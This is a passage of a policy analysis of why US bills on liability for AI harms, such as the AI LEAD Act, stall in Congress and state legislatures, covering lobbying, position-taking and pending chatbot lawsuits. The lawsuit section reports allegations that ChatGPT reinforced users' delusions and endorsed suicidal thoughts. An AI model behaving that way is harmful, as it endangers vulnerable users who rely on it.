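In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The table lists competitive races in which AI groups spent at least $250,000. It includes only races that White (2026) could report in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* the day after the election. White is a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
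|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
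| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |

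Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back both campaign mainly on AI regulation, and Guardrails Alliance wants more of it. The safety-backed side did somewhat better in these races, but it lost in Alabama and in the Bores primary. Stan put the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million.

These results are poor evidence of what voters or legislators think about AI liability. Democrats did well that year, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some of their gains to anger over data centres. A group that had backed the same Republicans because of any other issue would probably have lost too.

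A group's win rate also depends heavily on which races it enters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

White thinks such groups get much of their influence from legislators' fear of becoming the next target. If so, the spending might keep members from supporting a bill even when the group's candidates lose, though the fear should fade if the group does badly in an election. Fear of Leading the Future could have affected Congress in 2026, but it cannot explain earlier failures, because the group started only in August 2025. The national rulebook the group wants would also need a majority in both chambers, and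 Congress has not passed one.

### When each side can block the other

The clearest example of a deadlock comes from privacy law. In 2020 the Washington State Senate voted 46 to 1 for a privacy bill that left enforcement to the attorney general. The House added a private right of action and passed its version by 56 to 41. Both chambers had a majority for a privacy law, but Bryant reported in *Washington Privacy Act fails for second time* that they could not agree on enforcement, and the bill died.

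A federal privacy bill had similar trouble in 2024. According to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, the House committee's chair dropped a civil rights provision that some Republicans objected to, and the bill lost support among Democrats and advocacy groups. Ted Cruz opposed letting people sue, and House Republican leaders did not want to take the bill up. The sponsors of self-driving bills had also found that a concession to one side lost them votes on the other, in their case over forced arbitration and preemption.

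Bills to discourage private lawsuits, for example by limiting damages, lawyers' fees or class actions, have also rarely passed Congress. In *Rights and Retrenchment in the Trump Era*, Burbank and Farhang (2018) collected 500 such bills from 1973 to 2014. Only 11 became law, about 2 per cent. Burbank and Farhang thought only three of these mattered, the laws on securities lawsuits in 1995, prisoners' lawsuits in 1996 and class actions in 2005. Business groups and Republicans had wanted many of the proposed changes for decades, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress for most of the period from 1995 to 2006.

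Burbank and Farhang blamed the failure of bills to restrict lawsuits on the number of points at which opponents can block a bill, and on the fact that people fight harder to keep a right than to gain one. Groups that mobilise against such a bill also make it prominent enough for Democratic senators to filibuster. In 2017 the House passed two bills to restrict lawsuits, and neither became law. But in the same year Congress cancelled a new federal rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. A special procedure for cancelling recent rules prevented a filibuster, and Vice President Mike Pence broke a 50 to 50 tie in the Senate.

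A business-backed change passed when it needed only half the Senate, so the filibuster seems to account for some of the blocking that people attribute to trial lawyers. The comparison is imperfect because consumers had barely begun to benefit from the new rule, so they had less to lose than people whose existing rights were under threat.

The 2 per cent figure only partly supports the idea of a two-sided deadlock. Burbank and Farhang studied the enforcement of federal rights, while a liability shield like the RISE Act would mainly limit claims under state tort law. They also did not count failed bills that would have widened the right to sue, so their data cannot show whether the two sides fail equally often.

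History suggests that organised interests do not always stop liability bills. From the late 1960s, Congress passed many laws that let people sue and recover their lawyers' fees. Private lawsuits under federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. Congress laid most of the groundwork for this rise when Democrats controlled it under Republican presidents, because Democrats did not trust those presidents' agencies to enforce the laws. Democrats will again control Congress under a Republican president from January 2027, but the parties are further apart now than they were then.

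*A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang, 2021) found that the two parties' agendas in Congress no longer fit the old pattern of Democrats favouring lawsuits and Republicans opposing them. Hawley's work on the AI LEAD Act is consistent with that finding. A Republican committee chair is therefore a less reliable ally for business than in the 1990s, at least when the defendant is a technology company.

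The deadlock theory fits the states less well. Bills to shield AI developers from liability failed in California and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislatures and there is no filibuster like the US Senate's. Trial lawyers may have had enough allies there to stop the bills in committee, but Democratic legislators may also have disliked the shields without any lobbying, so evidence that the groups made a difference is still needed.

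### How to tell whether lobbying killed a bill

Most bills die whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the death of a bill that opponents lobbied against is weak evidence that lobbying killed it. A simple comparison of opposed and unopposed bills would not settle the question either, because lobbyists tend to fight bills that have a chance of passing and ignore the rest. Opposed bills might therefore pass more often than ignored ones even if lobbying works.

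Interest groups also have reasons to exaggerate their influence. In June 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Cost Drivers Fail to Move; Cost Cutters Still Alive* claimed that "strong opposition" from the chamber and its allies had stopped several bills from advancing. The chamber's members pay it to stop such bills. Sponsors have their own reason to exaggerate that influence, since blaming lobbyists is easier than admitting that colleagues disliked the bill.

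The chamber's account of another bill, SB 310, is more useful because it describes an argument that legislators could have found persuasive. The bill would have let workers sue for certain penalties over wages and hours. According to CalChamber (2026), business groups objected that the bill's author was reopening a 2024 compromise on workplace lawsuits. The bill failed to pass the state Senate by its January deadline. To show that this argument caused the failure, one would need to know how many senators supported SB 310 before they heard the objection.

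The best evidence would be a record of support that fell after lobbying began. A private vote count might show that a committee had a majority for a liability bill until a trade association met several committee members. Emails or drafts could show that a chair dropped a planned markup at a group's request. Without such records, researchers can compare the outcomes of similar bills that differ mainly in how much opposition they attracted, as Kistner and Shor did, and check whether the difference in outcomes disappears in a legislature where the supposed mechanism is missing.

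A threat to lobby is weaker evidence that organised interests stop bills. In 2019 a California bill to widen consumers' right to sue over privacy violations failed. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that technology lobbying groups had said they would fight any proposal that could lead to a flood of consumer lawsuits. The threat might have lost the bill votes, or the bill might never have had enough votes to pass.

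Among the self-driving bills, the AV START Act comes closest to meeting the test, because its sponsors added limits on forced arbitration after opponents asked for them. That is good evidence that the opponents changed the text, but not that they stopped the bill.

The timing of Dingell's withdrawal from the SELF DRIVE Act fits the idea that consumer groups persuaded her, but she gave no reason in her prepared remarks.

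The AI LEAD Act gained cosponsors after its introduction, so the public record shows no sign of lost support. Lobbyists may have kept other senators from cosponsoring the bill, or persuaded the committee's chair not to schedule a markup, but the chair could have made that choice without being lobbied.

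## The view that sponsors introduce the bills to take a position

Sponsors may get most of what they want from a bill on the day they announce it. They may be position-taking, which means acting publicly to show voters or donors where they stand, whether or not a law results. People who blame committee chairs or lobbyists assume instead that the sponsor wants the bill to become law and that someone else stops it. If sponsors introduce many liability bills to take a position, that would explain why the bills fail and why similar ones keep coming back.

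### What a sponsor gains from a bill that fails

The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), identified the activities that help members get re-elected. One is claiming credit, or persuading voters that the member personally made the government do something. This works for a dam in the member's district but works badly for a national law, because 535 members share the responsibility and voters can't easily check who did what. Mayhew argued that on large questions, members rely on saying what voters and interest groups want to hear, and "the position itself is the political commodity". Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, quote his remark that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects".

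Few voters could tell which senator was responsible for a new AI product liability law, but they can easily understand a senator who says parents should be able to sue a chatbot company.

A bill that cannot pass may even be useful to its sponsor. Senator James Vardaman of Mississippi campaigned for years on repealing the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying people the vote because of their race. Mayhew cites the political scientist V. O. Key, who called this "an utterly hopeless proposal and for that reason an ideal campaign issue". Because repeal never passed, Vardaman could promise it at every election without having to answer for the results.

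Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress very little effort. Congress's own lawyers help draft the text, no colleague has to agree to it, and members can introduce as many bills as they like. Mayhew quotes a House member who introduced about 60 bills a year and liked being able to say, "when I get cornered", that he had introduced a bill on the subject in 1954.

Suppose introducing a liability bill takes a senator 1 unit of effort and brings favourable attention worth 3. Negotiating with the committee, companies and trial lawyers would take another 10 units and raise the bill's chance of becoming law from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. If the senator values the law at 50, those five percentage points are worth only 2.5, so it makes sense to introduce the bill and not negotiate. When the bill lapses, the senator can reintroduce it for the same gain. A senator who valued the law at 300 would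 negotiate, because the extra chance would be worth 15.

It is less clear how much attention a bill brings. Mayhew thought voters probably gave little weight to claims like the one about 1954. He also found the electoral effect of positions hard to measure, and his evidence mostly concerns members' votes rather than the bills they introduced.

### Bills that parties expect to lose

Parties also use bills this way. *Rewarding Dysfunction* (Gelman 2017) studies "dead on arrival" bills, which the majority party brought to the floor although everyone involved knew they would fail. A bill counted only if it had no chance of becoming law under the Congress and president of the day, even as part of a larger package. Gelman found 270 such bills between 2003 and 2012.

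Gelman argued that the main audience for these bills was allied interest groups, since most voters do not follow such fights. The groups mentioned the bills in their scorecards and television advertisements, more often to praise members of the majority party than to attack them. Those members gained more politically from these bills than from bills that could become law. The trial lawyers and child-safety groups that endorsed the AI LEAD Act are a similar audience. But every bill Gelman counted reached the floor with party backing, whereas most liability bills never leave committee, so his results do not show how many of those are introduced only to take a position.

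Frances Lee's *Insecure Majorities* (2016) linked this behaviour to close competition for control of Congress. When either party could win the next election, both have more reason to stress their differences and less reason to help the other pass laws. Lee drew on members and staff who openly described staging votes for this purpose, and on state legislatures, where the parties were further apart in states with closer competition. Washington Monthly's review of the book, *Why Does Congress Do So Little* (2017), gives an older example. In 1948 President Harry Truman called a special session of Congress, knowing that the Republican majority would not pass his programme, and then campaigned against the "do-nothing" Congress.

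Lee's theory fits the AI bills that only Democrats sponsor better than it fits the AI LEAD Act. Because a Republican, Josh Hawley, and a Democrat, Dick Durbin, sponsored that act together, it makes it harder for either party to tell voters that the other protects technology companies. If Hawley and Durbin were taking a position, they were probably doing so for themselves rather than for their parties.

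### How to recognise a serious attempt

Introducing a bill takes little effort, so steps that take more work or require giving something up are better evidence of a sponsor's intentions. The table lists five such steps.

| Sign | Why it suggests the sponsor wants a law | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor seeks a hearing on the text | Witnesses and colleagues can find its flaws | A hearing also gives the sponsor publicity |
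| Members of the other party cosponsor it | Most Senate bills need votes from both parties | Signing on costs almost nothing |
| The sponsor redrafts it after objections | The sponsor gives something up to win votes | Revised drafts often circulate privately |
| The sponsor sits on the committee that has the bill | The sponsor can press the chair and offer amendments at a markup | The chair can still refuse to act |
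| The sponsor tries to attach it to a must-pass bill | This may be its best chance of becoming law | Members can file amendments that they know will not get a vote |

Mayhew gives an example of how little cosponsorship can mean. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a proposal to withhold trade concessions from the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without paying high exit fees. One senator said that signing offended nobody, while refusing might offend Jewish voters. But a version of the proposal became law in January 1975, so a bill can succeed even if many of its supporters signed only to take a position.

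The AV START Act, the Senate's 2017 bill on self-driving cars, had nearly all of these signs and still failed. The signs are evidence of a sponsor's effort, but a sponsor can work hard on a bill that has too little support to pass.

### Hawley's request in December 2023

Hawley tried to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 13 December 2023. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he asked the Senate to take the bill from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately, which left no opportunity to amend it. He called it "a simple bill" that would let parents sue AI companies as they could sue any other company.

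Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the committee had not debated Hawley's bill, heard testimony on it or marked it up. He compared it with a 2017 bill that narrowed Section 230 for websites profiting from sex trafficking, which had 70 cosponsors and extensive committee debate before it passed with only two votes against. He also thought Hawley's bill was too broad and would let trial lawyers sue every AI company. Hawley reminded Cruz of his earlier support for letting people take technology companies to court. Cruz replied that he was "quite open to using exposure to liability", but in a targeted way, and offered to work with Hawley.

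Most of the signs suggest position-taking. ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee in June 2023. Senator Josh Hawley and his cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal, led a subcommittee of a different committee, Judiciary, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Hawley's office. Hawley also had good reason to expect an objection, because groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had written to Senate leaders against the bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

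Hawley also overstated what the bill would change. He told the Senate that a parent could do nothing in court if a chatbot urged their child to commit suicide. Yet he also said that every AI company he had asked at a hearing agreed that Section 230 did not protect it, in which case a parent could already sue. His office publicized the failed request that day in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), with the words "Blocked on Senate Floor" in the headline, and again the following year in *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*.

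Some evidence goes against this view. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, written by a critic of the bill, mentions rumours that Hawley had planned to "hotline" it beforehand, which means privately asking every senator's office whether anyone objects. A private attempt brings no publicity, so if the rumours were true, he probably wanted the bill to pass. He also had few other options, because he was in the minority party and did not lead the committee responsible for the bill. The Senate does sometimes pass bills by unanimous consent, as it did twice with the DEFIANCE Act, Durbin's bill on sexual deepfakes.

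The request also revealed what Cruz objected to and what he might accept, which was useful because he became the committee's chair in 2025. But Hawley did not offer to narrow the bill during the exchange. He answered that treating AI companies like any other company was the right place to start.

A request for unanimous consent does not by itself show position-taking. Hawley also made one for the STOP CSAM Act, which had overwhelming bipartisan support in committee, and a Democrat objected (The Hill, *Democrat blocks request to strip tech companies of legal immunity*). In autumn 2026, a Republican objection similarly blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, although the Senate had passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

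### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act looks more like a serious attempt to pass a law. Durbin had already announced that he would not run again when he introduced it in September 2025, so it could not help him win re-election. Hawley had won re-election in 2024 and would not face Missouri voters again until 2030. Durbin, Hawley and Peter Welch, who became a cosponsor in March 2026, all sit on the Judiciary Committee, which has the bill. The text is also much longer and more detailed than a sponsor would need for an announcement.

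The sponsors have done less since then. Durbin previewed the bill at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing where three parents testified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but that was before he introduced it. There is no public sign that the sponsors have redrafted it or tried to attach it to another bill. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote on their bill to test AI systems, but Solender reported no similar request for the AI LEAD Act.

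Hawley got a different bill through the same committee. In October 2025, a month after the AI LEAD Act, he introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and let the government prosecute AI companies for harming children. The committee approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). The AI LEAD Act seems to have been a lower priority, perhaps because Hawley pushed harder for the GUARD Act or because his colleagues found it easier to support.

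Hawley has backed three AI liability bills with three different Democrats: Blumenthal in 2023, Durbin in 2025 and Chris Murphy in 2026. Roll Call reported that he announced the latest, on AI agents, the day before he chaired a hearing on the subject, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to the hearing. The timing could fit a senator mainly seeking attention, who might announce a new bill whenever AI was in the news. But the 2026 bill covers only reckless conduct, a narrower target than the AI LEAD Act's, and a senator trying to find a version that could pass might make the same change.

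### Repeated introduction as preparation

Failed bills can also prepare the way for a later law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment come together. These moments, which he called policy windows, often close quickly, so supporters need to have a proposal ready. Kingdon used the term "softening up" for the years of bills, speeches and hearings that get colleagues used to an idea beforehand.

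In September 2026, existing AI proposals got new attention after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products, Solender reported. One was a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch". Its sponsors could promote it immediately because they had already written it.

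Gelman found that even bills meant to fail can help a party prepare to legislate. His Good Authority article, *House Democrats are sending dead on arrival bills to the Senate*, summarises the research behind his book *Losing to Win*, which followed 226 such bills. Party leaders use them to settle disagreements among their own members and win support from interest groups, so that the party has a bill ready if it later controls Congress and the White House. Democrats used the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act this way late in George W. Bush's presidency, and it became one of the first laws Barack Obama signed.

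But most of the bills Gelman studied never became law. In 2020 he predicted that a House vote on the Justice in Policing Act would almost guarantee it serious consideration if Democrats won control of Congress and the White House. They won, and the House passed it again in 2021, but negotiations in the Senate collapsed. The argument is even weaker for bills like the AI LEAD Act that never get a vote, because members do not have to take sides on them.

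The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act is evidence that repeated introduction can lead to a law. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first version in 1995, when genetic testing was new and people feared that insurers would use the results against them. Later versions also covered discrimination by employers, and workers can now sue over it. The bill failed in six successive Congresses before George W. Bush signed it in 2008.

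Slaughter and her allies wanted a law, and the extra years gave them time to widen the bill. But reintroducing it repeatedly may not be why it passed. The Senate unanimously approved versions in 2003 and 2005, and the House, then under Republican control, voted on neither. After Democrats took control, the House passed the bill 420 to 3. Those votes suggest that House leaders had been holding up a bill that most members already supported.

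Right after Hawley and Cruz's exchange in 2023, Texas Republican John Cornyn spoke about another law that had taken several attempts to pass. The Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act lets the families of people killed on 11 September 2001 sue foreign governments accused of supporting the attackers. Versions introduced in 2009, 2011 and 2013 lapsed before Congress passed it in 2016 over Obama's veto.

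Reintroducing a bill does not always build support for it. The SELF DRIVE Act had unanimous committee support in 2017, but after several more introductions it received no Democratic votes in 2026.

Sponsors who keep returning to AI liability may also be trying to build a reputation among colleagues rather than win votes at the next election. In *Legislative Entrepreneurship in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2000), Gregory Wawro studied members who put sustained work into developing bills and building coalitions for them. He found little evidence that voters or donors rewarded this work, but it did help members win leadership positions in the House.

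### Why one bill rarely reveals a motive

Sponsors who want a law and sponsors who want attention are hard to tell apart, because both introduce bills, recruit cosponsors, hold press conferences and say the same things. Durbin said he looked forward to passing the AI LEAD Act into law, but almost any sponsor would say that. Lee had the same difficulty with whole parties. She wrote that researchers cannot work out intentions from votes or amendments alone, so she compared several kinds of evidence, including what members and staff said about their own strategies.

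A single sign does not help much in identifying serious attempts to pass a law when such attempts are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 100 liability bills are serious attempts, and that 60 per cent of those have a cosponsor from the other party, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Then 12 serious bills and 24 others would have such a cosponsor, so a bill with one would have only a one in three chance of being serious.

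Comparing several bills by the same sponsor, such as Hawley's GUARD Act and AI LEAD Act, is more informative, as is checking whether a sponsor changes a bill between Congresses in response to objections. Private drafts and vote counts would be better still, but they rarely become public while the sponsors are in office.

Sponsors can also have mixed motives, and one who is looking for votes can still produce a law. Mayhew gives the example of Warren Magnuson, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. After nearly losing his seat in 1962, Magnuson took up consumer protection to improve his reputation. His committee later handled the 1966 vehicle safety law, which included a clause preserving common-law claims.

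## The view that too few legislators want the change

A bill can fail because too few members want to change the law, even if it has a sincere sponsor, a friendly chair and no lobby against it. If liability bills stall for this reason, they would have failed even without the chairs and lobbyists who get the blame. Support for the AI LEAD Act looks thin. Only five senators, including its sponsor, have signed on, whereas the 2017 bill on sex-trafficking websites had 70 cosponsors before it passed. But members often vote for bills they have not cosponsored, so the comparison shows only that few senators were eager.

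### Why a simple majority is not enough

The main theory behind this view comes from Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), which argues that a bill's fate usually depends on the vote needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. Political scientists call the member who casts that vote the pivot. In Krehbiel's model, as described in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the median legislator proposes a bill or accepts present law, and the filibuster pivot decides whether debate can end. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

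On the liability scale, present law is at 4 and the median legislator wants 6. This time no committee chair prefers present law, and the bill reaches the Senate floor. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the 41 senators who want the least liability can block any increase. The pivot is the 41st, who wants more liability than the other 40. If her ideal is 4.5, she will accept a new law no higher than 5, which is as far above her ideal as present law is below it. The median legislator therefore has to settle for 5.

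Now suppose the president is at 3 and vetoes any increase. If all senators vote, an override takes 67 of them, so the 34th in the line holds the deciding vote. If that senator is at 3.8, present law is already slightly higher than he wants, so he will not vote even for 4.1. The law stays at 4, although as many as 66 senators might have supported a small increase and nobody kept the bill from a vote.

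The outcome depends heavily on how much liability present law imposes. In the table, the legislators and president are the same as before, but the 41 senators who want the most liability can also filibuster a cut. The most moderate of those 41 is at 7.5.

| Present law | Where the law ends up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | The override pivot prefers 6 to a law this low |
| 3 | 4.6 | The override pivot accepts nothing higher |
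| 4 | 4 | The override pivot rejects any increase |
| 7 | 7 | Senators who want more liability filibuster a cut |
| 10 | 6 | Even those senators prefer 6 to a law this high |

With these numbers, no law between 3.8 and 7.5 can change. According to the notes on Krehbiel's book at adambrown.info, gridlock results from moderate existing policies, supermajority rules, and differences in what members want.

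Current tort law on AI is fairly moderate in this sense, since it gives developers neither full immunity nor strict liability for everything. The law on sexual deepfakes was closer to the first row of the table. Victims had few clear ways to sue the makers, hardly any senator wanted to defend that, and the Senate twice passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection.

The model can also explain why the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act have both stalled. With the median legislator at 6, a shield that lowered liability would lack even a simple majority, while a bill that raised it would have a majority but not the support of the pivotal legislators. Krehbiel thought divided government made little difference to gridlock, which also occurs when one party controls both Congress and the White House. Republicans held both in 2018, when the AV START Act failed for lack of Democratic votes.

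It is less clear that President Trump would veto a liability bill. Leake & Andersson noted that his December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy but did not address liability for harm from AI products. The firm could not tell whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act. If Trump would sign a modest bill, the example predicts a law at 5, but no sponsor has yet won even a small increase in developers' liability.

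If this claim is right, the state bills that failed without such a filibuster lacked an ordinary majority. In Congress, the pivots' real preferences are unknown, so anyone can explain a failed bill afterward by supposing that a pivot disliked it. Testing the claim requires votes or polls, and few of these bills have had a recorded vote.

### Competition for time

Some members might support a liability bill but think other work matters more. Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature*, a chapter of their book on Congress, argue that a bill's subject strongly affects its progress. Congress has to renew expiring programmes and respond to outside events, and these "compulsory" issues leave less time for everything else. A Senate committee staffer told the political scientist John Kingdon, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation" (quoted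 in Adler and Wilkerson 2013, *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points*).

Congress creates many of these deadlines itself by passing laws that expire, such as the law authorising the highway programme. That deadline gave members a reason to negotiate in 2026, and the rules for driverless trucks went into the same bill. Tort law has no expiry date. If Congress does nothing about AI liability, no programme closes and no payments stop, so leaders can put the subject off every year with little consequence for themselves.

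Congress also passes fewer and longer laws than it used to. The average fell from about 750 laws per two-year Congress in the 1940s and 1950s to about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*. Over the same period, the number of pages rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000. A sponsor with a separate liability bill is competing for fewer places, and may do better to get the text into a large package.

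Time matters most for bills that members dispute. The Senate leader may have to win two votes to end debate, each with a waiting period before it and up to 30 more hours of debate after it. Even a bill with the 60 votes needed to end debate can therefore take about a week of Senate time, and a leader will hesitate to spend that week on a bill that may have only 55.

Compulsory work does not seem to fill the calendar as completely as the theory suggests. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, a memo to a House committee on modernising Congress, Adler warned that Congress increasingly fails to renew programmes regularly and leaves some running on "autopilot". Leaders can evidently skip even work with a deadline. That might free time for a liability bill, or it might mean Congress is so short of time or agreement that optional bills have even less chance.

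### The case for leaving liability to the courts

Other legislators oppose these bills because they think judges are handling the subject well enough. People with this view do not necessarily want AI companies to escape liability. Ted Cruz, for example, was open to targeted liability when he blocked Josh Hawley's bill, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules.

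Defence lawyers add that product liability has traditionally been a matter of state law. Jamie Lanphear, of the law firm Reed Smith, thought a uniform federal product liability law "appears unprecedented". A filibuster blocked an attempt to pass one in the 1980s, and Lanphear expected the AI LEAD Act to fail in its current form too.

Judges can already act under existing law, sometimes quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that within about a week a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

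Opponents also think it is too early to write definitions into a statute. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that "ordinarily" results from one. Courts reason similarly about exploding appliances, but people understand how appliances normally behave. Lanphear objected that a large model's behaviour depends on its training data, its guardrails, where a company deploys it and what a user types, so it is hard to say what ordinarily happens. The bill also counts the "distortion of a person's behavior" as harm, and Lanphear asked how anyone would prove it. A claimant who proved that a design was "manifestly unreasonable" would not have to identify a safer alternative, but Leake & Andersson pointed out that the bill does not expressly define the term.

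Lanphear also criticised the bill's findings, which cite teenagers' deaths after they used chatbots, because no court had yet ruled on who was liable for those deaths. If Congress legislates on disputed facts and gets them wrong, the mistake may take decades to correct. Section 230 dates from 1996, and courts must now work out how it applies to chatbots. When a judge gets a rule wrong, a higher court can overrule it, and courts in other states can decline to follow the decision.

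The last objection is that vague duties deter useful products. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the AI LEAD Act and Hawley's AI testing bill would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" and would set the United States back. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from a chatbot that helps people manage anxiety. If its lawyers think there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50 million verdict, the expected loss is $500,000, and the company keeps selling the chatbot. If a vague new statute raises their estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and the company withdraws the chatbot from the people it was helping, even though the product is no more dangerous than before.

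The same incentive is useful when a product really is dangerous. A company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to make the product safer or withdraw it, which is what supporters of liability want. Existing law is also vague, so lawyers already have to guess how it applies. The objection is strongest against the bill's least familiar terms, such as behavioural distortion, and weaker against its rules on warnings, which Leake & Andersson found close to traditional product liability law.

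Congress could reduce the risk of bad definitions by giving the law an expiry date. A later Congress would then have to revisit liability by a deadline, like the one that pushes Congress to pass the highway bill.

### The supporters' reply and the chatbot suits

Supporters of a statute reply that courts are adapting slowly and inconsistently. US courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, but Lanphear acknowledged that recent decisions have allowed product liability claims against software and AI systems. A family's chances may depend on where it sues until appeals courts settle the question.

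The leading chatbot cases show how long this can take. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family alleged that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but did not.

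The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine's case among others. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge granted the request to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on traditional product liability theories and allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

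In August 2026, a year after the Raine family sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Lawyers filed the Habib case and three others in October and expect all four to join the coordinated proceeding.

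The suits over shootings raise a harder question, because the people harmed did not use ChatGPT. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting that February. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). They accuse the company of negligence and supplying a defective product.

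A woman has also sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, a widow of one of the victims responded that the First Amendment did not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling on either point could matter well beyond Florida, since many claims over harm to non-users depend on whether a developer owes them any duty.

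Different courts may also rule on the same events. A man killed another person and himself after ChatGPT fed his delusions, according to one suit. The deaths led to both state and federal cases. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that the federal judge refused to wait for the state case because it might not resolve everything.

State governments are adding more cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did the same on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states share lawyers, and their complaints have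 long passages in common, but they filed separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, may now answer similar questions. Iowa also has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Many suits will probably end before a court decides the legal questions they raise. In July 2026, a federal judge mostly refused to decide the states' social media case against Meta without a trial. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reported that the trial was expected to begin the following month. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. A settlement can bring money and changes to a product, but it binds only the parties and gives other judges no ruling to follow. Character.AI and Google also agreed in January 2026 to settle the case of the fourteen-year-old in Florida, which had produced the early ruling that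 a chatbot could be treated as a product.

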